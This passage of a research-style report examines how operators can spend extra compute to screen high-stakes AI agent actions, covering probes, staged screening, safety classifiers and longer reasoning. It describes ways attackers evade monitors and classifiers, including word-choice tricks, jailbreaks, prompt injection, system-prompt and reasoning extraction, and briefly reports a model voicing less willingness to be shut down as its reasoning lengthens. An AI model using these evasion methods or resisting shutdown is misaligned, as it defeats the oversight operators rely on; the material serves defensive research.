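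The probe also relied too much on individual words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Requests for "responsible money laundering" could get past it, and a harmful request scored lower when it followed a request for a Barcelona travel plan. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its accuracy significantly. For agents, those examples would have to teach the probe to distinguish the one step that changes a patient's record from the hundred that only read records, since every step mentions the same serious subject.

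McKenzie and colleagues recommend the probe as the first step in staged screening, in which a check that uses little compute runs on everything and a check that uses more runs only on what the first one selects. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which used a quick test to reject most of the picture. Staged screening has also worked for classifiers that screen AI models for misuse, where a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's performance while using little more compute than the probe alone.

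The detector with 90% recall and 5% false alarms could serve as a first stage, flagging actions that account for 5.68% of the compute. A second check might use twice the action's normal compute, confirm 95% of the flagged actions that are truly high-stakes, and clear 95% of the false alarms. The second checks would then add 11% to total compute, and the hundredfold multiplier on the actions still flagged would add 92%. The total increase would be about 104%, compared with 562% without the second check, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 85.5%.

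Security teams already filter far more aggressively. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a system for detecting computer intrusions on 422,509 events a day. Simple detectors reduced these to 4,732 signals, and the system combined related signals so that only 85 alerts a day went to a language model. The model cost between 7 and 76 cents a day.

But a later stage can't recover what an earlier one has discarded. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested detectors on a type of web attack they had not been trained on, in which a request tries to reach files outside the permitted folder. The main model escalated 99% of these attacks when it received all the traffic. When a cheaper model first chose which 20% of the traffic to pass on, the system escalated 79% of the attacks with one cheap model and 19% with another.

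The first stage should therefore err on the side of flagging. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes caught substantially more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%. Flagging this often works only if the second check also uses little compute, since a check that uses twice the normal compute adds 60% to the total if 30% of actions reach it.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with scores nearest the median to a language model, then averaged its score with the original one. This matched the accuracy of some language models used alone, with a third to half of the compute. The method suits their balanced data, where half of the cases are high-stakes and the doubtful ones lie near the median. If only 0.8% of cases are high-stakes, the median case is plainly harmless, and the operator should pass on the highest-scoring cases instead.

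### Sending critical work through a few points

An operator can also reduce the need to detect high-stakes actions by restricting who can take them. Gooen compared this to a company that lets only a few employees use its bank account. For the payments migration, the operator could give ordinary agents a copy of the database and withhold the password to the live one. The agents could investigate, write scripts and test them freely. To change the live database, they would have to submit a finished script to a single service that holds the password, and the operator would spend its extra compute there.

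Recall for direct changes to that database is then close to 100%, because they can only be made through the service. The only false alarms are trivial scripts. If one action in 10,000 goes through the service and uses an average amount of compute, spending 100 times as much on it adds about 1% to total compute. Checking is also easier, since the service receives the whole script at once instead of one command at a time.

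The boundary that triggers extra compute has to be narrow. OpenAI's sandbox, for example, lets the agent read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but requires permission for anything else. If 7.2% of actions cross that boundary, as in the snapshot, using a hundred times the compute on every crossing raises total compute by 713%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, many of those crossings are ordinary network requests or simple scripts. An operator would want a second, narrower boundary around the few kinds of access that could do serious damage.

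People also weaken boundaries that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed their agents to run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Python is a general programming language, so this rule lets an agent do almost anything. A password that individual users don't have is harder to give away. But the service that holds it becomes an obvious target for attackers and holds up work when it breaks, so the operator has to protect it.

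Some critical work has no natural checkpoint. An agent might introduce a flaw into ordinary code, and the flaw might do damage months later in a system the operator has never heard of.

### Harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps

Selecting individual actions for extra checking works poorly if the harm comes from a combination of actions. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. Each step is routine, but together they leak a secret. Even checking the email with a hundred times the compute could miss the leak if the checker has no information about where the note's contents came from.

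Low rates of harm per step can also be misleading. If one step in 1,000 does harm, independently of the others, a run of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one harmful step. Yu and colleagues tested this with recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material an agent reads may contain prompt injections. They tuned one gate to keep the rate of harm per step below a limit, and it did. But at three of the four settings they reported, harm occurred in as many runs as with no gate, between 13.3% and 22.5% of them.

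Their alternative is to tune the gate on whole runs. They replay past runs at different thresholds and count a run as harmful if any harm on a fixed list happens before the gate stops the run. They then choose the most permissive threshold that keeps the expected share of harmful runs within a budget. Thresholds chosen this way kept harm within the budget on average, although with strict budgets the gates stopped almost every run. The gate scores a proposed action by tracing data from private sources to the action that would send it out. This tracing relies on recorded links between files or on exact copies of the text. When the researchers removed both, the gate prevented no more leaks than having no gate, so a paraphrased secret with no record of its origin would get through.

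A simple rule can catch some of these combinations. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that tracks whether the agent has read any data. Once it has, the gate assigns the highest class to every call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In recorded attacks, the gate stopped all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could identify, while a rule that asks before every write stopped 18. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the gate asked permission nine more times than the write rule did. All 11 additional catches came from treating a request for a web page as a possible way to leak data, so the advantage may not carry over to other attacks.

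Adding up the estimated risk of each step is less promising. When Zhang and colleagues limited the accumulated risk of every simulated run, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of compute. Runs that had reached the limit used compute on low-risk steps near the end. However, every harm in the simulation comes from a single bad action, so it didn't test whether the method can catch dangerous combinations of actions.

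Monitoring whole runs also takes more compute. A monitor that rereads the full history at every step of a 100-step run reads 5,050 steps' worth of text instead of 100. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) found that small models can do some of this monitoring. When attackers had split a harmful task into pieces, monitors that followed the sequence scored at least 0.90, even when they ran on a model with 2 billion parameters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against prompt injection, one version of the monitor scored only 0.58 to 0.71, regardless of model size.

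Some harms build up over many runs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an unrecoverable collapse. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes "trajectory neglect", in which people assessing risks focus on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or single incidents, and so underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. Using extra compute on selected actions does little to reduce these harms, because no single action is much worse than the rest.

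The objection therefore limits what concentrated spending can achieve, but nobody has measured by how much. If all the expected harm came from identifiable actions, a detector with 90% recall and measures that prevent 90% of the harm from the actions it flags would reduce the expected harm by 81%. If a third of the harm builds up from steps that no detector would select, the same system would reduce the total by 54%, and even perfect detection and prevention couldn't reduce it by more than two thirds.

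## Screening requests and outputs with safety classifiers

A detector that selects actions for extra scrutiny can also block them. A safety classifier is a model that reads a user's request or an AI system's output and scores how likely it is to break a set of rules. If the score passes a threshold, the system usually refuses the request or cuts off the answer. Anthropic has published detailed figures for classifiers that keep its chatbots from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

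Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people bypass this training with prompts called jailbreaks. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them.

### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) generates training data for a classifier from a written set of rules, called a constitution. The rules list forbidden categories, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allowed ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, along with answers to them. Other programs create more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known jailbreak techniques. Each example's label comes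 from its original category, forbidden or allowed, and the researchers train a language model to predict the labels. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

Adding examples generated from the allowed list made the classifiers over 40% more robust, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless conversations. This is probably because the added examples show more precisely where the boundary between allowed and disallowed content lies.

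The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the request before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and predicts after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. This second classifier can stop an answer mid-sentence, so users don't have to wait for a check on the finished text.

### What the 2025 classifiers cost and achieved

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against human attackers. They invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for security researchers, and offered up to 15,000 dollars for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody had submitted one that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it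 impractical to deploy.

The second version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a longer list of allowed content. It covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. The protected system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data, compared with 14% without classifiers. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

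Most of that extra compute went to processing the input. In a sample of real traffic, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and answers 607, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens. Agents would have the same problem because they reread a long history at every step.

The false alarms mostly affected people with legitimate technical questions. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a broad exam-style benchmark but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set of science questions.

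An imperfect classifier can still provide a lot of protection when an attacker needs many successes. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a 50-step process, assuming that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best attacker's results suggest that jailbreaks would produce detailed answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed answers for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8%, if every answer is detailed, to about two in a million. The model exaggerates the protection to some extent, since a real novice could ask follow-up questions and recover from mistakes.

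An agent with access to a payments database can do serious damage with a single destructive command. A classifier that misses 5% of such commands leaves 5% of that risk in place.

### Making the classifiers cheaper

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through harmless material, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when classified without the request. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced because a larger model now processed the answers.

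They then reduced compute with staged screening. A classifier about a third the size of the full one screened all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it to the full classifier. Staged screening, a newer model and more efficient software together used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. In the final version, a probe on the protected model's own activations replaced the small classifier and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. For that traffic, the system combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the full classifier at 0.45.

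The table compares the four systems. A serious weakness is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Classifier compute (two classifiers = 100%) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
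| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then full one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then full classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system used less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. If the two separate classifiers add about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as measured in 2025, the final system adds about 0.8%.

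The evidence that the final system is also safer is weaker. At the rate attackers achieved against the two separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed some of the questions, the rewards and the protected model between tests. No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the version with the small classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

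The final system seems to work well partly because it combines two different kinds of detector. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, averaging the scores of the probe and the full classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the small and full classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The small and full classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly than the probe and the full classifier did, so they were more likely to miss the same ones.

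### Whether a much larger budget would help

Anthropic's final system has a multiplier of only about 1.008. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some launches. That is 16 units of safety reasoning for every 84 of other work, a multiplier of about 1.19. A hundredfold multiplier on a selected action, far above any in these experiments, would allow about 12,000 times the extra compute that Anthropic's final system uses.

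The best evidence for using larger classifiers comes from Sharma and colleagues, who trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. The larger ones consistently caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate, and they generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

But a larger classifier doesn't always perform better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which read a written policy and reason about whether content breaks it, come in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives their F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. Both models scored 82.9% on one moderation benchmark, and on another the larger scored 79.3% and the smaller 79.9%. These benchmarks contain mostly ordinary content, so a larger model might still do better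 against determined attackers.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make up for less training either. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its models that reason from the policy. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained Haiku classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that they instructed but didn't train for the task. Even when Sonnet reasoned before deciding, it was less robust than the classifiers and cost more.

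A reasoning model is more useful when the rules are new or change often, because editing a policy is faster than retraining a classifier. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and relatively large amounts of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and the reasoning model reviews only that. OpenAI therefore already uses more safety compute on some topics than on others, and to some extent more around launches.

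A larger budget might do more to reduce false alarms than to catch additional attacks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the block, although the model soon answered it normally. Spending more compute on flagged requests could let more legitimate biologists through without loosening the rules for everyone. In Redwood Research's terms, the developer would get the same safety for a smaller loss of usefulness.

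Anthropic also reduced the harm from each false alarm. When the classifiers flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. An agent could similarly continue with read-only access while a slower check examines its proposed command.

Developers can also have a large model assess its own conversations, without running a separate large classifier. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. At a 1% false alarm rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority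 ones. The method has also detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. But the assessment comes after the response, so by itself it can't prevent an irreversible action. It also depends on the model's honesty, which makes it a poor defence against a scheming model.

Other tools translate a model's activations into text, which might reveal plans that the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

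Extra compute may be more valuable before deployment, when developers can use it to look for attacks. Anthropic aimed to build an internal method that finds at least as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system met this goal in October 2026, in a comparison with bounties on the company's biological weapons classifiers. Although attackers can automate their searches too, fixing a weakness found this way improves every later use of the classifier, so developers don't need to predict which actions will be dangerous.

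None of these results shows how well classifiers would protect an agent's high-stakes actions. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot with preset questions and left other uses untested. An operator could write a similar constitution for database work that forbids deleting live tables but allows deleting test copies. The classifier would then need to know which database the agent was connected to. It might recognise a forbidden command but miss a migration script that follows every rule and still puts the wrong amount in a customer's account.

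Some failures occur regardless of the classifier's size. During the 2025 tests, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A larger gap came to light in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biological weapons classifiers had not been running on those chats. Before paying for a larger classifier, an operator should make sure that every high-stakes action passes through its existing one.

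## Longer reasoning before an action

The simplest way to spend more compute on a high-stakes action is to have the agent's own model reason for longer before it acts. This needs no second model, and most vendors already offer it as a setting. Experiments since January 2025 suggest that longer reasoning helps a model apply clear rules, but that the benefit shrinks as the reasoning gets longer, and that some models gain almost nothing.

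### How operators control the length

Each reasoning token requires another pass through the model, and later tokens, including those in the answer, can build on it. A longer chain of reasoning therefore gives the model more computation and more room for intermediate steps, such as listing every table a migration touches and checking each one.

Vendors usually let customers choose an effort level, but the model still decides when to stop. *JFinBench* (2026) tested models on questions from Japanese financial certification exams. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 900 tokens per question at its lowest setting and 10,900 at its highest, and the cost rose about ninefold, from 6 cents to 56. GPT-6 Astra wrote only 4,800 tokens at its highest setting, so top settings aren't equivalent across vendors.

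Researchers who run open models can directly set the length of a model's reasoning with a method called budget forcing. They choose a number of reasoning tokens in advance. When the model reaches that number, the software inserts an end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer:" to make the model answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning early, the software removes the end marker and adds the word "Wait" so the model keeps reasoning.

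Multiplying an agent's reasoning by 100 raises the cost of a step by less than 100 times, because that cost also includes rereading the agent's history. Adding 16,000 tokens of reasoning to the 5-cent step from the earlier example raises its cost to 85 cents, 17 times as much. At 100 tokens a second, the extra reasoning also adds nearly three minutes.

Models barely lengthen their reasoning when the stakes are higher (He et al.), so the operator has to raise the reasoning setting for the selected actions.

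### Clear rules and ambiguous ones

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack (*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*). They had two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer, without training them against the attacks or warning them about the methods.

Many of the tasks were artificial, so that it would be clear whether an attack had worked. In one group, the model had to solve an arithmetic or other math problem and ignore a marked span of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. In another task, the model answered a factual question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output a particular word.

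The researchers also varied the strength of the attacks. One attack filled the marked span with false examples, and another used a program that made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. In the mathematics tasks, the first attack succeeded more often as examples were added, but at any fixed length its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The planted web instructions also stopped working in most settings. In a few cases, attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning increased, probably because a model that reasons very little can't work out what the attacker wants.

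Human attackers were harder to stop. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview produce forbidden content at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at the other levels, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and about 20% at each of the top three. The extra reasoning gave useful protection by roughly doubling the number of attempts attackers needed, but it did not stop them from succeeding.

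Longer reasoning did little against a program that rephrased requests for help with harmful acts. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The program usually began by removing any sign of bad intent, which often left a question that the model's rules allowed it to answer. The automatic grader then compared the answer with the original harmful request and counted it as a successful attack. For instance, it treated a general account of how people used to get away with plagiarism as help with cheating.

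Part of this failure therefore comes from the measurement. But an operator can face the same problem with real actions. If the rules don't make clear whether the agent may do something, more reasoning can't reliably produce the answer the operator would have wanted.

According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs four things to respond safely under attack:

- It can separate the parts of its input, so that it can tell instructions from data.
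- Safety rules exist that define what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
- The model knows those rules, either from its input or from training.
- The model can apply the rules to particular cases, including cases unlike its training data.

Their experiments show that longer reasoning helps with the fourth. They compare the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but still needs someone else to write good laws.

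For the payments migration, the operator has to provide the rules. They could require that every customer's balance be the same before and after, and that the agent delete no table until it has successfully restored a backup. The agent can then spend its extra tokens checking each line of the script against these rules, which it could not do if its only instruction were to be careful.

### Training models to reason about written rules

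An operator can put the rules for one migration in the agent's instructions but can't list every rule that might matter. Developers therefore train models on general safety rules. OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of the rules and trains it to recall and reason about them before it answers.

This training affects what the model does with extra tokens. A model without it may use a longer chain only to work out how to complete the task, even when the task is harmful. A trained model can also use the chain to determine which rule applies and whether the case falls under it. In their misuse tests, Zaremba and colleagues left the safety rules out of the prompt and relied on what the model had already learned about them.

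### Longer reasoning in open models

OpenAI did not show whether smaller models would benefit or say exactly how it had lengthened the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues answered both questions in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025). They used budget forcing on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, setting budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens.

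In the prompt injection test, each model had a main task and some material to work on that contained an unrelated instruction. The prompt told the model not to follow that instruction. QwQ-32B ignored it in about 35% of cases with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. In a second test, attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and the share of cases in which QwQ-32B kept the secret rose from about 60% to 80%.

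These gains are large, but they took 160 times as much reasoning, and QwQ-32B still followed the planted instruction a quarter of the time, which is too often for irreversible actions. The gains also depended on the explicit rule in the prompt, since longer reasoning gave the model more chance to notice the rule and follow it.

Longer reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of them at every reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues suggest, as OpenAI's researchers did, that this is because such requests are often ambiguous.

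### When the reasoning itself can do harm

All these results are based only on the final answer. Wu and colleagues repeated their tests on the reasoning, counting a failure whenever it contained harmful text such as the secret or the planted instruction. By this measure, longer reasoning made every kind of attack more successful. Another model, R1-Qwen-14B, avoided the planted instruction about 90% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its resistance to revealing secrets fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores on harmful requests dropped by 20% to 40%.

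They explain this with a short probability argument. Let *E*ₗ be the event that at least one of the first *L* reasoning tokens is harmful. If a chain contains a harmful token among its first *k* tokens, it also contains one among its first *k* + 1. The probability of *E*ₗ therefore can't fall as *L* grows. If each token also has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, then

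Pr(*E*ₗ) ≥ 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

With *p* at one in 10,000, the probability is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

The first half of the argument is true by definition. The second half assumes that every token carries some minimum risk, which may not be true. A model that has spotted a planted instruction and dismissed it might have almost no chance of writing it out again. The argument also counts any appearance of harmful text as a failure, even when the model quotes the planted instruction to reject it.

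How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that someone using prompt injection usually cares only about the final output, so the sharp fall in that test is less worrying. Someone who wants a password or dangerous instructions can take them straight from the reasoning. Many vendors hide the reasoning, partly to prevent this, but attackers can sometimes still extract it. In a public contest, participants extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

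Hiding the reasoning also doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons, because a harmful passage in the reasoning can then be an action. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models they could call outside software while reasoning. One model, Phi-4-reason, avoided all unsafe calls with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so the size of the effect in a working agent is uncertain.

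An operator can remove most of this danger by limiting what the agent can access while it reasons. If a separate service holds the password to the live payments database, the agent can reason for as long as the operator likes without being able to change any payments.

### Which models gain from extra compute

In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning helped less when the attacker made small changes to an image's pixels that led models to misidentify what was in the picture. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that these attacks still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning shown, compared with 46% in the original tests.

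McDonald and colleagues proposed an explanation in October 2025, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. It holds that extra compute protects a model more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model has to interpret an input well enough to follow instructions about it. If the attack makes the model misinterpret the input, the model will reason at length about content the input doesn't contain.

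To test this, the researchers compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that reads images and text. One had no training to resist altered images, one had a little, and one had a lot. Each version classified 200 images by choosing among 30 answers, with and without written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training against attacks | Altered images, no reasoning | Altered images, reasoning | Original images, no reasoning | Original images, reasoning |
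|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% | 62.0% | 72.5% |

On the original images, reasoning helped all three versions by about the same amount. On the altered ones, it added 6.5 percentage points for the untrained version and 11 for the heavily trained one, a difference of only nine images. Only the two trained versions' gains were statistically significant by the researchers' test. Greater size didn't make up for a lack of this training. Two much larger models without it, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 points on the altered images, and neither gain was significant.

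A harder test showed a clearer difference. The attacker could use the model's parameters to adjust an image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. The researchers added compute crudely, by repeating a defensive instruction up to five times in the prompt. Against the heavily trained version, the attack needed 25 steps on average without the instruction and 63 with five repetitions. Against the untrained version, it needed six steps without the instruction and seven with it. When the researchers allowed only smaller changes to the image, the lightly trained version benefited too.

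They also tested InternVL 3.5, a model built to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens made it significantly more robust only after they trained its image-reading component to resist attacks. One altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in 2,048 tokens. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that the snout was absent and gave the wrong answer.

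If the hypothesis also holds for text, an operator should choose a resistant model for its high-stakes actions before spending compute on longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues warn that training against attacks can make a model worse at ordinary work, and they suggest it mainly for models intended for security. This would fit Gooen's expectation that the market will offer several grades of agent. But the experiments mostly used small image models, so they are weak evidence about text attacks on leading models.

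### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy even when nobody is attacking the model. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks that produce this effect. In one, the model has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits there are. The prompt also includes a riddle that gives a 61% probability that they are two particular varieties. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Their reasoning included the simple answer, two, but then returned to the irrelevant probability.

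The researchers chose these tasks to expose the problem, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary work. But an agent's history contains a lot of irrelevant material, so before asking for a long chain of reasoning about the payments migration, an operator might do better to give the model the script, the database structure and the rules, and leave out most of the log.

Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they were willing to be turned off. As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning grew longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness fell from 60% to 47%, although most models' answers on safety questions stayed stable. A stated preference is weak evidence of how a model would behave. Still, developers who test a model only with short reasoning could miss problems that appear with long reasoning, so they should test it at the effort level they plan to use for dangerous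 actions.

Attackers can also exploit long reasoning. Fortune (2025) described an attack that fills a model's reasoning with harmless material to distract it from a harmful request. The attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% with extended reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues had seen signs of this in their own tests. At all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The models seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. The researchers also found that an attacker could get a model to reason less, which made o1-mini in particular easier to fool. They suggest monitoring for unusually short reasoning. An operator could hold back an action when the reasoning is far shorter or far longer than usual for that kind of action.

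### Results on newer models

In tests on newer models, longer reasoning improved safety a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) used requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model connects pieces of a long input. OpenAI's gpt-oss models responded safely 27.0% of the time at low reasoning effort, 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. Going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning, but the improvement was less than half as large as from low to medium.

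Wu and colleagues had found no such benefit on harmful requests, probably because the requests they tested were openly harmful, so the model had little to work out. Extra reasoning helped the gpt-oss models understand what someone was asking for. It might also help an agent notice that several harmless-looking changes to a database would together erase a customer's payment history.

Reasoning effort now seems to matter much less against prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such attacks. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports similarly small effects for agents that operate a computer. Extended reasoning lowered the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from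 14.4% to 12.0%. Against Mythos Preview, the rate was 0.39% with standard reasoning and 0.43% with extended reasoning.

The choice of model therefore matters far more than the effort setting, and newer or more capable models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), prompt injections succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano.

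Separate safeguards can also prevent more prompt injection attacks than longer reasoning. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without the company's safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and reasoning off, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test environments. The safeguards cut successful attacks by about 98%, while moving GPT-5.6 Terra from low to high effort cut them by about 9%. This comparison is rough because the attacks and models differ, but the gap is wide enough that an operator worried about prompt injection should add safeguards before lengthening reasoning.

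### Getting the same answer every time

A model can also fail at a simple task it usually gets right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants.

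The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a family correctly across repeated attempts, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score. The researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these failure rates are probably higher than they would be on randomly chosen everyday questions.

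The consistent score is more relevant to high-stakes actions, because an agent may get only one try at a migration and has to complete many steps correctly. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time, independently, and any mistake spoils the task, it will fail more often than it succeeds at a task with 23 or more steps.

Longer reasoning fixes only some of these mistakes. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text and symbols. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists the most common visual errors, including misjudging positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A model that has misread a picture may only build on the mistake as it reasons, as with the weevil's snout. An operator should therefore give its agent the database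 structure as text instead of a screenshot.

When Kelly and colleagues required only one success in four attempts, the five best models scored 100%. These models could solve the problems but didn't do so every time. A single chain of reasoning, however long, gives the operator one answer and doesn't show whether another attempt would have produced a different one. Several separate attempts can reveal such disagreement before the agent acts.

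## Generating many candidates and keeping the safest

In best-of-n, a model generates several separate candidates for the same action, and the operator uses only the one that a verifier scores highest. Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is safe, but the verifier's mistakes limit how safe the chosen one can be. Beyond a certain number, extra candidates can even make the chosen one less safe.

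### How best-of-n works

For the payments migration, the procedure has four steps:

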